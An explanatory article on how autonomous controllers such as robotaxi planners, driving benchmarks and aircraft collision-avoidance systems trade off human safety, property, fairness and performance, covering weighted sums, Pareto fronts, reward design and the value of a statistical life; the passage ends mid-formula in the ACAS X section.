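# Trade-offs among human safety, property protection, fairness and performance in autonomous control

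## What does an autonomous controller have to trade off, and how are its goals measured?

An autonomous controller is software that chooses a machine's actions without a person approving each one. Examples include the software that drives a robotaxi, aircraft collision avoidance systems, and the automatic switches that disconnect parts of a power grid. Designers give a controller several objectives, which are quantities it should keep low or high. A self-driving car, for example, should injure nobody, damage nothing, spread danger fairly among the people around it, and get its passengers to their destination on time.

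Usually one action does well on human safety, property protection, fairness and performance. Occasionally none does, and the software gives up some of one objective to get more of another, whether or not its designers wrote down that trade-off. The problem is most complex for road vehicles. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, pointed out that every aircraft collision is catastrophic and that a vehicle on a track can avoid collisions in only one dimension, whereas a car can compare several ways of crashing and steer for the least bad.

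### The planning loop

The planner is the part of the software that picks the vehicle's path. It runs in a loop, often around ten times a second. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a version with four steps. The planner first generates a set of candidate trajectories, which are planned paths through space and time. A neural network then predicts where each nearby road user will probably be over the next few seconds, and the planner uses the overlap between those predictions and each trajectory to compute a chance of collision and an expected harm. Next, it sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity, moving any that exceed a set maximum risk to a lower level. Finally, it takes the trajectories in the best level that isn't empty, adds up penalties for risk, discomfort and lost time, and picks the one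 with the lowest total. The vehicle follows that trajectory for a single time step before the planner repeats the loop with new sensor data.

Newer planners learn much of this from data, but many still score a list of candidate trajectories and choose the one with the highest score. In *SparseDriveV2*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) combine 1,024 path shapes with 256 speed profiles to form 262,144 trajectories. Their planner scores shapes and speeds separately, discards most of them, and fully scores only the combinations that remain. When they enlarged an older planner's list from 1,024 to 16,384 candidates, its score on a driving benchmark rose from 85.0 to 87.4. The score was still rising at that size, but the next doubling ran out of memory.

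Deployed systems have the same outline, with a second check added. In Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one large model predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the robotaxi, and a separate onboard layer verifies them. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes that layer as a backstop against any path that breaks a physical limit or risks a collision. Waymo trains the driving model in simulation with rewards and penalties. Another model, the Critic, grades its driving on safety, obedience to traffic law, smooth turning and comfortable braking. Neither account gives the size of the rewards. In a system of this kind, much of the trade-off between objectives is made during training and need not be written into the vehicle's code.

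Public benchmarks are more open about their numbers. *NAVSIM* (2024) is a test that takes real recorded scenes, asks a planner for a four-second trajectory and scores the result:

score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC ("no collisions") is 1 for a clean run, 0 if the car is at fault in hitting a road user, and 0.5 if it hits a static object. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. Inside the bracket, EP is progress along the route, TTC is 1 if the car never comes within a set time of a collision, and C is 1 if acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay under fixed limits. *DriveWLA* (2026) still uses this formula unchanged.

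Under this formula, a car that covers its route perfectly but clips a bollard scores at most 0.50. A car that never moves despite having open road ahead, and stays clear of everyone, scores higher, at 7/12 (0.58). *NAVSIM* reports that the top three places in its 2024 competition stayed the same when all the terms in the bracket were weighted equally. That is reassuring about the ranking of planners, but it has little bearing on whether clipping a bollard should lower the score more than never setting off.

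### Four kinds of objective and their measures

Most of the measures below are based on risk, which is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by the severity of the harm. Goodall calculates a trajectory's risk by multiplying the severity of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. In his example, a bus veers into a car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can swerve off the bridge, which is certain to cause a severe crash, or hit the bus head-on in a moderate crash. It can also try to squeeze past, which ends well if the bus corrects its course and very badly if it does not. The car cannot compare these options without probabilities and severities. Goodall thought that estimating probabilities was the harder technical problem, but that assigning severities was harder morally because somebody has to rate death, injury and vehicle damage on one scale.

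For human safety, the usual measure is the probability of an injury of at least some given severity. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), engineers generally model it by logistic regression, a statistical method that produces an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at low speeds and steep in the middle. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted such curves to US crash records. Their main input is the change of speed that a collision forces on each party, which for party A is

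Δv = (mass of B) / (mass of A + mass of B) × closing speed

If a 3,000 kg shuttle hits a cyclist from behind while moving 5 metres per second faster, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg, the cyclist's speed changes by about 4.9 metres per second and the shuttle's by 0.15. An injury-risk curve then converts each change into the probability of an injury of grade 3 ("serious") or worse on the scale that trauma doctors use. Impact energy, half the mass times the speed squared, is a cruder substitute that needs no medical data.

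Speed is the main variable in these curves. *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death*, which used US figures from 2007 to 2009, put the average risk of death for a struck pedestrian at 10% at 24 miles per hour, 50% at 41 and 90% at 55. Monfort and Mueller (2025) drew new curves from 202 US pedestrian crashes and found that the height of the hood's front edge also matters. In the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) summary of that work, *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians*, the serious-injury curve for a typical pickup starts rising at lower speeds than the curve for a typical car and rises more steeply.

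Some omissions are deliberate. *Passenger and heavy vehicle collisions with pedestrians*, a study of German crash data, includes the pedestrian's age and sex among its predictors. Geisslinger and colleagues left both out, in line with ethics committees that reject weighing people by personal characteristics, although including them would have made the forecast of harm more accurate. Their estimate of how likely an injury is therefore depends partly on a value judgement about which inputs to use. They also declined to rank death against a lifelong disabling injury.

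Repair cost is the natural measure for property. *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?* (Goodall, 2016) called it simple enough to estimate, because insurers have long experience with it. But repair cost leaves out the weeks someone spends without a car, and it ranks a scratch on a limousine above the destruction of a courier's only bicycle. Research planners often treat property even more crudely. Geisslinger and colleagues exclude it from their harm model because, they argue, personal injury must clearly take priority. The *NAVSIM* score halves for a collision with any static object, whatever the object costs.

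Fairness is the hardest of the four goals to define, and the *NAVSIM* score has no term for it. One common measure is the average difference in risk across all pairs of road users. Goodall illustrates why such a measure might be wanted with a 2014 Google patent. A car in the middle lane has a large truck on its right and a small car on its left, and it moves slightly away from the truck. This lowers the overall risk but shifts more of it onto the small car, simply because it is small. Goodall argued that this would hardly matter if one driver did it, but might if every driverless car followed the same rule.

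The gap between two people's risks does not reflect why one is at greater risk, such as whether that person ran a red light, or who gains from the manoeuvre. It is also zero when everybody is in equally great danger, and it depends on whose estimate of the risks is used. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) point out in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that a car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may assess the manoeuvre as safe, while the other driver, who cannot see it coming, faces uncertainty. They simulated 683 traffic scenarios. When the automated vehicle counted risk from the others' standpoint as well as its own, its own risk cost rose by 7.5% to 8.7% and that of each other road user fell by 8.4% to 22.3%. The other vehicles followed fixed tracks and did not react, so the size of these changes is less certain than their direction.

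Performance usually means delay or progress along the route, together with comfort, which planners measure by acceleration and jerk. These quantities are the easiest to record, but the vehicle's own delay leaves out the drivers queuing behind it. It also doesn't reflect that thirty seconds matter more to a patient in an ambulance than to someone going shopping. In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gerdes and Thornton (2016) suggest that the priorities might reasonably differ between vehicles. For example, a taxi could put more weight on its passengers' comfort, and an ambulance could put more on keeping a wide margin around pedestrians.

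### Real conflicts and apparent ones

Gerdes and Thornton write that in the vast majority of situations, a car can drive smoothly, obey every traffic law and avoid every collision at the same time. A dilemma arises when no steering or braking command satisfies all of these requirements, and it need not be a matter of life and death. For example, a car faces a dilemma when it must cross a double yellow line to avoid a crash.

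Suppose a planner has two ways around an obstacle that are equally fast and equally damaging to property, but one injures fewer people. The planner can discard the more harmful one. The options that remain after all such eliminations form the Pareto front, where switching from one option to another improves one objective only by worsening another. The objectives conflict only when more than one option remains, and even then the conflict may depend on which options were considered and how their outcomes were predicted.

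That last condition deserves suspicion, because a planner that lacks skill or information can make a choice look harder than it is. *ConsistencyPlanner* (2026) improved on collisions and on staying on the road, but sometimes made less progress than an older planner, mainly because it was too hesitant at intersections. The scores don't show whether the delay was necessary for safety or the planner simply handles intersections badly. The paper proposes adding a progress objective to trajectory generation, which may show how much of the delay was necessary. The experiment with longer candidate lists supports the same suspicion, since a planner with a short list can miss a trajectory that would have been better on every measure.

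Missing information has a similar effect. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, describes a trade-off between the strength of a safety guarantee and the caution it imposes. It adds that a planner can drive more smoothly and less cautiously if it prepares for several possible futures and commits only when it becomes clear which one is happening. Some of the performance that seems to be lost to safety is therefore lost because the planner does not yet know what other vehicles will do. In one of Tolksdorf and colleagues' merging scenes, the automated vehicle accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its motion well, and slowed to merge behind them when they could not. The researchers set those levels of uncertainty by hand, so the scene illustrates the mechanism but does not show how often it operates.

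### Why zero risk is not available

A controller cannot avoid these trade-offs by putting safety first and accepting no risk. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, studied what he called the freezing robot problem, in which a crowd becomes so complex that the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless evasive moves. These moves can be dangerous; one robot in his trials hit a wall while making way for people.

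Uncertain predictions can make a robot freeze in a crowd, because the area where each pedestrian might be grows with every second of forecast until the areas cover the whole floor. Trautman showed that a robot can freeze even with perfect predictions. If people walk towards it shoulder to shoulder, a planner that treats their paths as fixed finds no way through, even though they would step aside. The planner also needs a model of how people and robots make room for each other. Trautman tested this in a university dining hall, over 488 runs. A planner with such a model did about as well as human operators at densities near one person per square metre, and a planner without it behaved unsafely more than three times as often. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) addressed the same problem with a policy that the robot learned by trial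 and error.

So freezing in a crowd is largely a failure of skill, and the cooperative planner was safer and more capable. But skill does not eliminate risk. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any later time. A car with other cars on all sides has no such action, since any of them may swerve into it. This situation arises on every highway with more than two lanes, and banning cars from entering it would amount to "staying in the parking lot". Even a stationary car is at risk. Goodall gives the example of a car boxed in at a traffic light while a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. He also noted that a car that literally followed a duty never to let a human come to harm might not leave the driveway.

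Between the parking lot and recklessness there is a sliding scale, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a formula for one stretch of it. The distance that a car must keep from the car ahead, if it is never to hit it, is

d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + ρ·a)² / (2b) − w² / (2B)

or zero if that comes out negative. Here v is the speed of the car behind and w that of the car in front, ρ is the response time, a is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time, b is the braking it can count on from itself, and B is the hardest braking it assumes from the car ahead. Put both cars at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h), with a response time of half a second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. These values are only illustrative. The safe distance is 23 metres. Now drop the assumption about B and allow for a car ahead that stops instantly, as if it had hit a wall. The distance becomes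 35 metres. Those 12 metres buy protection against a very rare event, and the price is road space, for every car in the queue. No fact about braking fixes how rare is rare enough to ignore, and the three authors ask regulators to settle such parameters.

### A shuttle behind a cyclist

In a hypothetical example, a driverless shuttle comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow street lined with parked cars, and its planner finds five options. All the numbers are made-up averages over a million such encounters.

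| Option | Serious injuries per million encounters | Property damage per million encounters | Delay per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Pass at speed | 10 | $40,000 | 0 s |
| B. Pass slowly | 6 | $80,000 | 16 s |
| C. Wait behind | 1 | $100,000 | 30 s |
| D. Stop until the street is empty | 0.99 | $100,000 | 600 s |
| E. Pass wide and strike parked cars | 3 | $5,000,000 | 20 s |

The risk and damage per encounter are small. Option A carries a one-in-100,000 chance of a serious injury, and the damage in option E averages $5, which suggests mostly minor damage, such as scuffed mirrors, and few written-off cars.

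No option beats another on all three counts. From fewest injuries to most, the options are D, C, E, B and A, with delays of 600, 30, 20, 16 and 0 seconds respectively. The safer of any two options is always the slower one, so all five lie on the Pareto front, whatever their property damage. Even E does, with more than fifteen times the property damage of the other four combined, because it is safer than B and quicker than C. Being on the front is only a weak reason to choose an option, and different decision rules lead to different choices.

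The table is also more exact than any real one could be. C and D differ by one serious injury in 100 million encounters. An operator counting injuries would need around 80 billion encounters each for C and D before the difference was twice its standard error. Waymo's whole record is a little over 200 million miles. A real planner would have to take its injury figures from models such as the speed curves above, so the figures would be affected by everything those models omit.

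The table has no column for fairness. Its injury figures combine cyclists and passengers, although a cyclist would suffer nearly all the harm in a collision with the shuttle, which is much heavier. It is the passengers who save thirty seconds when the shuttle takes A instead of C.

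## What does a weighted sum of goals commit the designer to?

A weighted sum turns several objectives into one score. For the shuttle behind the cyclist, it could be

J = w₁ × serious injuries + w₂ × dollars of property damage + w₃ × hours of delay

The designer chooses the three weights, and the planner chooses the option with the lowest J. Doubling all the weights doesn't change how the options rank, so only the ratios between weights matter. Each ratio sets how much of one goal the planner will give up for another. If a manoeuvre avoids one serious injury and adds h hours of delay, J falls by w₁ and rises by w₃ × h, and the two changes cancel when h = w₁/w₃. A designer who sets w₁ to 10 and w₃ to 0.01 because the simulated shuttle drove well with those values has also decided that avoiding one serious injury is worth up to 1,000 hours of delay.

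Leaving property aside, waiting behind (option C) avoids nine serious injuries per million encounters compared with passing at speed (option A), but adds 30 million seconds, or 8,333 hours, of delay. That is about 926 hours per injury avoided. The planner waits only if its weights set a rate above this. A weighted sum also applies the same rate everywhere, so the tenth injury trades for as many hours as the first, and 3,600 passengers losing a second each count the same as one passenger losing an hour.

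### Rates that nobody meant to set

Leaving an objective out sets a rate too, because its weight is then zero. The decision by Geisslinger and colleagues to ignore property damage sounds cautious, but in the shuttle example it backfires. With all five options available and property at zero, any rate between about 794 and 1,389 hours per injury makes E the winner, and the shuttle scrapes past the parked cars at a cost of $5 million per million encounters. If the designer counts property at face value, E can win only when an hour of delay costs more than about $5,300. (Their own planner has a safeguard against this, since it moves trajectories that end in a collision to a lower level of validity.)

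Rescaling a term can also change the rate at which it trades against other terms. The same planner has a term that averages risk across all detected road users, so that the term's range doesn't depend on their number. But the penalty for lost time covers only the vehicle's own journey. So, on the averaged term alone, a cut in one cyclist's risk that justifies ten seconds of delay when the planner detects two road users justifies only two seconds when it detects ten, even though the cyclist is in the same danger.

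### An option that no weights select

Option B (pass slowly) is on the Pareto front, but no set of positive weights gives it the lowest J. Using A in half the encounters and C in the other half would average 5.5 injuries and $70,000 of damage per million encounters, and 15 seconds of delay. B has 6 injuries, $80,000 and 16 seconds, so the mix is better on all three and has a lower J for any positive weights. The mix's J is the average of A's and C's, so at least one of them also has a lower J than B.

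This is a general property of weighted sums. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) distinguishes the Pareto front from the convex hull, which is the set of policies that some choice of weights makes best. Options in a dent of the front, like B, are on the Pareto front but not in the convex hull. A designer who tries many weights will see A, then C, and could easily conclude that no intermediate way of driving exists.

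### Would a coin toss do instead?

The shuttle could toss a coin at each encounter and get better averages than B. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) calls such a rule a mixture policy. *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) points out that once random policies are allowed, the Pareto front and the convex hull are the same set, so on that view B is not worth choosing.

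There is a decent case for the coin, because before the toss every cyclist faces a risk of 5.5 in a million instead of 6, and the average passenger saves a second. But after the toss, half the cyclists face a risk of 10 in a million and the other half face 1, and nothing about them or the street explains the difference. If a cyclist in the first group is hurt, the operator has to explain that the shuttle could have passed with 40% less risk but didn't because of a coin toss.

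*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) describes a technical version of this worry. Judging the average outcome can give a different answer from judging each outcome and then averaging the judgements. Suppose the passengers miss a train whenever the shuttle loses more than 20 seconds. The coin's average delay of 15 seconds is within that limit, but passengers miss the train on half of the coin's trips and on none of B's.

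The coin toss is therefore acceptable where only totals matter, as they do for an insurer paying for scuffed mirrors. It is harder to defend for injuries, and a limit on the risk in any single encounter would forbid it. A limit of 7 in a million rules out A and leaves B as the fastest option, and some weights then select B. A fleet could also do better than a coin toss by passing where the street is wide and the cyclist steady, and waiting elsewhere.

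Wanting the coin is also odd for someone who believes in a weighted sum. The coin's J is the average of the J values of two other options, so it can never be lower than the better of them. Anyone who finds the coin, or B, attractive cares about something that the sum leaves out.

### Recovering the rates in published rewards

Many driving planners use reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts itself to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is usually a weighted sum with the sign reversed, so that higher is better. Designers seldom write down its exchange rates, but anyone with the reward function can work them out. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did so for published research.

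They compared three trips: the car arrives, it crashes halfway, or it stays parked. Then they looked for the chance of arriving, p, at which setting off scores exactly as well as staying put:

value of parked = p × value of arriving + (1 − p) × value of crashing halfway

Let p be the probability of finishing a trip at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score. If crashes happen halfway through the trip on average, the break-even distance per collision is (p/(1 − p) + ½) × the length of the trip. Suppose, for illustration, that staying parked scores 0, finishing a 10 km trip scores 100, and crashing scores 50 for progress minus 250 for the collision. Then p is two-thirds, and the car should set off as long as it crashes less than once every 25 km. The designer would have to raise the penalty from 250 to about 10 million to require a million kilometres per crash.

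Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on autonomous driving and studied ten closely. Nine of the ten gave enough detail to compare how their rewards scored driving and staying parked. Under seven of the nine rewards, a car that crashed halfway scored higher than one that never left its parking space. Even the strictest reward favored driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. The teenagers' crash rate is a rough estimate, and one of the nine papers was about a racing video game, but a factor of 2,000 is large enough to allow for considerable error.

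These rewards were designed for research on learning in simulation, and their designers had a practical reason to keep penalties mild. An untrained agent that is penalized heavily for every crash may learn not to move. Knox and colleagues answered that a designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small collision weight and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Designers described their process to Knox and colleagues for eight papers, and in all eight the designers had instead adjusted the weights or terms by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. This method selects weights for their effect on one learning algorithm, and the implied trade-off between a crash and the other goals is a by-product.

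Later work has dealt with parts of this. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating a reward apart from the eight manual checks that Knox and colleagues proposed. It judged some of those impractical to do by hand and called for automatic checks. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) tracks safety, comfort and progress as three separate rewards and uses a program that searches a model's possible states to check, for example, that no reward rises once the situation is unsafe. *CRAFT* (2026) adds a separate safety signal to its reward for progress and rule-following. That signal penalises a car for moving where it must stop, and for slowness only after a check shows that the path ahead is clear. Both designs remove some perverse incentives, but the designer must still choose the size of the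 collision penalty.

### Putting a price on a small risk

Knox and colleagues suggested expressing every objective in money, so that the terms can be added without further weights. That requires a price for the risk of death, and governments already have one, called the value of a statistical life. It is the total amount that a group of people would pay to reduce their risk enough to prevent, on average, one death among them. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department keeps up to date, puts it at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

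Economists mostly estimate the figure from wages. They compare jobs that differ only in danger and measure how much more the dangerous ones pay. If each of 100,000 workers accepts an extra one-in-100,000 chance of dying in return for $142 a year, the group receives $14.2 million for one expected death. The department's method dates from a memo by Trottenberg and Rivkin (2013), *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life*, and the figure has risen since then through adjustments for prices and real incomes.

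The usual objection is that a life has no price, and that a figure drawn from wages measures how badly people need the money. Defenders reply that the figure applies to tiny changes in risk spread over many unidentified people, and that nobody is offering to sell a life for it. An agency that refuses to name a figure still implies one when it decides which crash barriers to build, and probably a different one for each road. Agencies also avoid the more objectionable implications by using the same value regardless of a person's income. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission tried valuing children's lives at double the adult rate, but according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, it returned to a single value for all ages in February 2026, citing legal and fairness problems.

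The reply is convincing for public budgets, where the people who pay and the people who benefit are largely the same. It is weaker for the shuttle because the cyclist, unlike the worker who gets the $142 in the wage study, gets nothing for bearing the risk that saves the passengers thirty seconds.

Even so, a rough price can be enough to decide many cases. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Economic Values Used in Analyses* lists a value of travel time next to the value of a statistical life, so its rulemaking already has an exchange rate between hours and deaths. If an hour is worth $20, a round number used for illustration, Option C is the best choice at any price for a serious injury between about $25,000 and $317 million. One-hundredth of the value of a statistical life is $142,000, well inside that range. Someone who thinks the official figure is wrong by a factor of five in either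 direction would still tell the shuttle to wait.

### What benchmark scores trade

Public benchmarks are the easiest place to see exchange rates in current use. CARLA, a driving simulator, runs a leaderboard that sends software along test routes. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the score for a route as

score = percentage of route completed / (1 + Σ c × number of infractions)

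where c is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for a vehicle, 0.60 for a static object, 0.40 for running a red light and 0.25 for running a stop sign. Three pedestrians therefore weigh as much as five static objects, and one pedestrian as much as four stop signs. A car that finishes the route and hits one pedestrian scores 50, the same as a car that drives perfectly and gives up halfway.

The formula isn't a plain weighted sum, so the rate at which it trades one goal against another changes during a route. On a completed route, hitting a first pedestrian lowers the score by 50 points, a second by about 17 more and a third by about 8 more. Under the older rule in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, each pedestrian hit halved the score. Suppose a car has covered 60% of its route and hit one pedestrian, and will hit another if it continues to the end. Stopping would leave it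 with 30 points under either rule. Finishing would give it 25 under the old rule but 33 under the new one, so the new rule favours driving on.

*Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) explains that the organisers made the change because, with multiplied penalties, software often scored higher by stopping early to avoid further deductions, which made the scores useless for comparing planners. The new rule hurts nobody in a simulator, but a team that used the score as a training reward would be training its software on the trade-off in that rule.

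The second version of *NAVSIM*, which Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, introduced, extends the formula from 2024. *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training* (2026) writes it out as

score = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

DDC and TLC are new multipliers for driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights. LK measures lane keeping, and HC and EC measure comfort. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026), from November, still uses this score as the benchmark's primary metric.

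In the weighted sum, drifting out of lane lowers the score as much as losing 40% of the progress that a reference planner could have made, and a near miss lowers it as much as not moving at all. A car that never moves but passes every other test now scores 0.69, up from 0.58 in the first version, because it also passes the added tests. For the collision multiplier, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, put vehicles in the same class as pedestrians and bicycles, so denting a car door and killing a pedestrian both reduce the score to zero. Once such a collision is unavoidable, braking before impact does not improve the score.

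In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the formula with human judgement on 1,166 pairs of trajectories. The two agreed on only 41.4% of the pairs, and the formula's exchange rates explain much of the disagreement. In 663 pairs, one car drifted out of its lane but made at least 20 percentage points more progress. The formula ranks the drifting car higher only when its lead exceeds 40 points, so a driver who edges around a stopped van often scores lower than one who waits behind it. In the other 503 pairs, only progress differed, so the faster trajectory always scored higher, but the annotator preferred the slower one in 304. The researchers had picked scenes where they expected the formula to fail, and one of them did all the annotation. The 41.4% figure does not carry over to ordinary driving, but the examples show how a fixed exchange rate misranks trajectories when the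 context changes.

Cao and colleagues had tried to soften the fixed rates by exempting the driving software from the penalty for breaking a rule if the human driver in the recording broke the same rule in the same scene. That helps with the stopped van, but Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* that numerical instability in the benchmark's software can make the replayed human drive fail a test. Planners then receive unearned credit for passing it.

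### Is one number enough?

These examples reflect a dispute about whether to reduce goals to a single number at all. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that maximising one reward could produce every ability we associate with intelligence. They saw no special difficulty in conflicting goals, since one reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives", and they regarded methods with several objectives as solutions to special cases.

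Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reversed the last point, arguing that a single reward is a special case of multiple rewards. They also argued that weighted combinations can never select options in a concave part of the Pareto front, and that no single number can represent a strict priority ordering. Software that has learned about each objective separately, they said, can adapt quickly when priorities change, and after an accident it can report which trade-off it made and what a different one would have led to. Their example was a self-driving car whose objectives cover travel time, energy, and harm to occupants, other people, animals and property. They observed that the engineers who build such a car are unlikely to be ethicists or lawyers.

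The argument from the dent works against weighted sums, but less well against single numbers in general. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) restates von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem on when a single number is enough. Someone's preferences must rank every gamble, contain no cycles, stay the same when the same coin toss comes before both alternatives, and satisfy a continuity condition, which strict priorities violate. Each outcome can then be given one number, and the best choice has the highest average. That number need not be a weighted sum of injuries, dollars and hours. It could drop sharply at 20 seconds of delay, for the passengers with a train to catch, and then B may well come first.

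However, giving up the weighted sum makes learning harder. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* explains that the replacement score no longer adds up step by step, so the best action can depend on what has already happened. The shuttle with the 20-second limit, for example, has to track how many seconds it has lost. A designer can add this total to the planner's inputs, but must first notice that it matters.

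The practical arguments for separate objectives are stronger because they hold even if the right single number exists, since nobody has written it down for driving. But separate objectives still require exchange rates. Knox and colleagues noted that after training with separate objectives, someone usually still has to choose how to combine them before the car can drive. At that point, people who did not write the software can at least see what would be lost under each choice.

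## What can a Pareto front show, and what does it leave open?

Before people can choose between objectives knowing what each choice gives up, someone has to work out which options are worth considering. Computing the Pareto front identifies these options without weighting the objectives, using only a comparison called dominance.

Suppose that lower is better on every objective, and write fᵢ(x) for option x's result on objective i. Option x dominates option y if

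fᵢ(x) ≤ fᵢ(y) for every objective i, and fᵢ(x) < fᵢ(y) for at least one.

The Pareto front is the set of options that no other option dominates. *Multiobjective Optimization*, an engineering textbook chapter, uses a stricter test for dominance, under which one option must be better than another on every objective. The two versions differ only when options tie on an objective, as happens in an example below. The chapter also distinguishes between options undominated by any tested so far and options undominated by any possible option, which matters for a planner with a short list of trajectories.

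### Sweeping the weights and setting caps

A designer can compute a front by sweeping the weights. For each set of weights, the designer finds and records the option with the lowest weighted sum. With positive weights, every option found this way is on the front, because any option that dominated it would have a lower sum.

For the shuttle behind the cyclist, suppose we count property damage at face value and an hour of delay at $20, and raise the price of a serious injury from $1,000 to $1 million in steps of $1,000. Option A (pass at speed) has the lowest total cost in the first 25 runs, and option C (wait behind) has the lowest in the other 975. The textbook chapter warns that evenly spaced weights don't give evenly spaced options in this way. Option D (stop until the street is empty) would have the lowest cost only at an injury price far above $1 million, and option B (pass slowly) doesn't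 have the lowest cost at any price because it lies in a dent in the front.

The other way is to cap every objective except one, find the best option on the remaining objective, then move the caps and repeat. Engineers call this the epsilon-constraint method. Here the designer caps injuries and property damage and looks for the shortest delay:

| Cap on serious injuries per million encounters | Fastest option with damage capped at $150,000 | Fastest option with damage capped at $6 million |
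|---|---|---|
| 10 | A (0 s) | A (0 s) |
| 6 to 9 | B (16 s) | B (16 s) |
| 3 to 5 | C (30 s) | E (20 s) |
| 1 or 2 | C (30 s) | C (30 s) |
| 0.99 | D (600 s) | D (600 s) |
| Below 0.99 | None | None |

All five options appear, including B. Caps are also easier to discuss than weights, since people can understand "at most six serious injuries per million encounters" without having seen the formula. But a designer can set a cap that no option meets, and the number of runs grows quickly with the number of objectives. If all objectives but one are capped, testing every combination of ten caps per objective takes 100 runs for three objectives and 100 billion for twelve.

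### Fronts for software that learns

A controller that acts step by step needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. The standard model for finding one is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward or penalty for each step. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) defines a multi-objective version in which each step returns a list of rewards instead of one. The shuttle might get separate rewards for avoiding injuries, damage and delay.

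Each policy has an expected total for every objective, so it can be plotted as a single point. A simple way to approximate the front is to train one policy for each of many weights or caps, run each policy many times to estimate its totals, and discard the dominated ones. The result is approximate because training may not find the best policy for a given setting, and the settings in between are untested.

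A cap on an average allows the coin toss again. Shakerinava and colleagues describe the usual capped version, the constrained MDP, as maximising one expected reward while keeping the expected values of the others within limits. If the shuttle may cause an average of seven serious injuries per million encounters, it can pass at speed two-thirds of the time and wait the rest. This meets the limit with an average delay of 10 seconds, which again beats B's 16 seconds.

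### Collisions against needless alerts

Aviation has the best-documented case of engineers tuning these trade-offs for a real system. Regulators require large passenger aircraft to carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which operates in roughly the last minute before a possible collision. It first warns the pilots that another aircraft is close, which is called a traffic alert. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to climb.

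TCAS follows hand-written rules. It extends both flight paths in straight lines, assumes the pilot takes five seconds to respond, and picks the direction that gives the most separation, then the mildest manoeuvre that gives enough. In *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010) observed that nobody could still justify some of these rules. They proposed that engineers agree on models and penalties and let a computer derive the logic. The proposal became the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), which the US standards body RTCA accepted in September 2018 as the successor to TCAS, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018).

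ACAS X models an encounter between aircraft as a Markov decision process. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) lists five variables for the version that tells pilots to climb or descend: the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the advisory already in force, and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. The actions are the possible advisories, including none. The transition probabilities allow for random accelerations by the other aircraft and for pilots who respond early or late. The model assigns a large penalty to a near mid-air collision, defined as the aircraft coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, and a small penalty to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

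The software then computes the expected cost Q of each action a in each state s:

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

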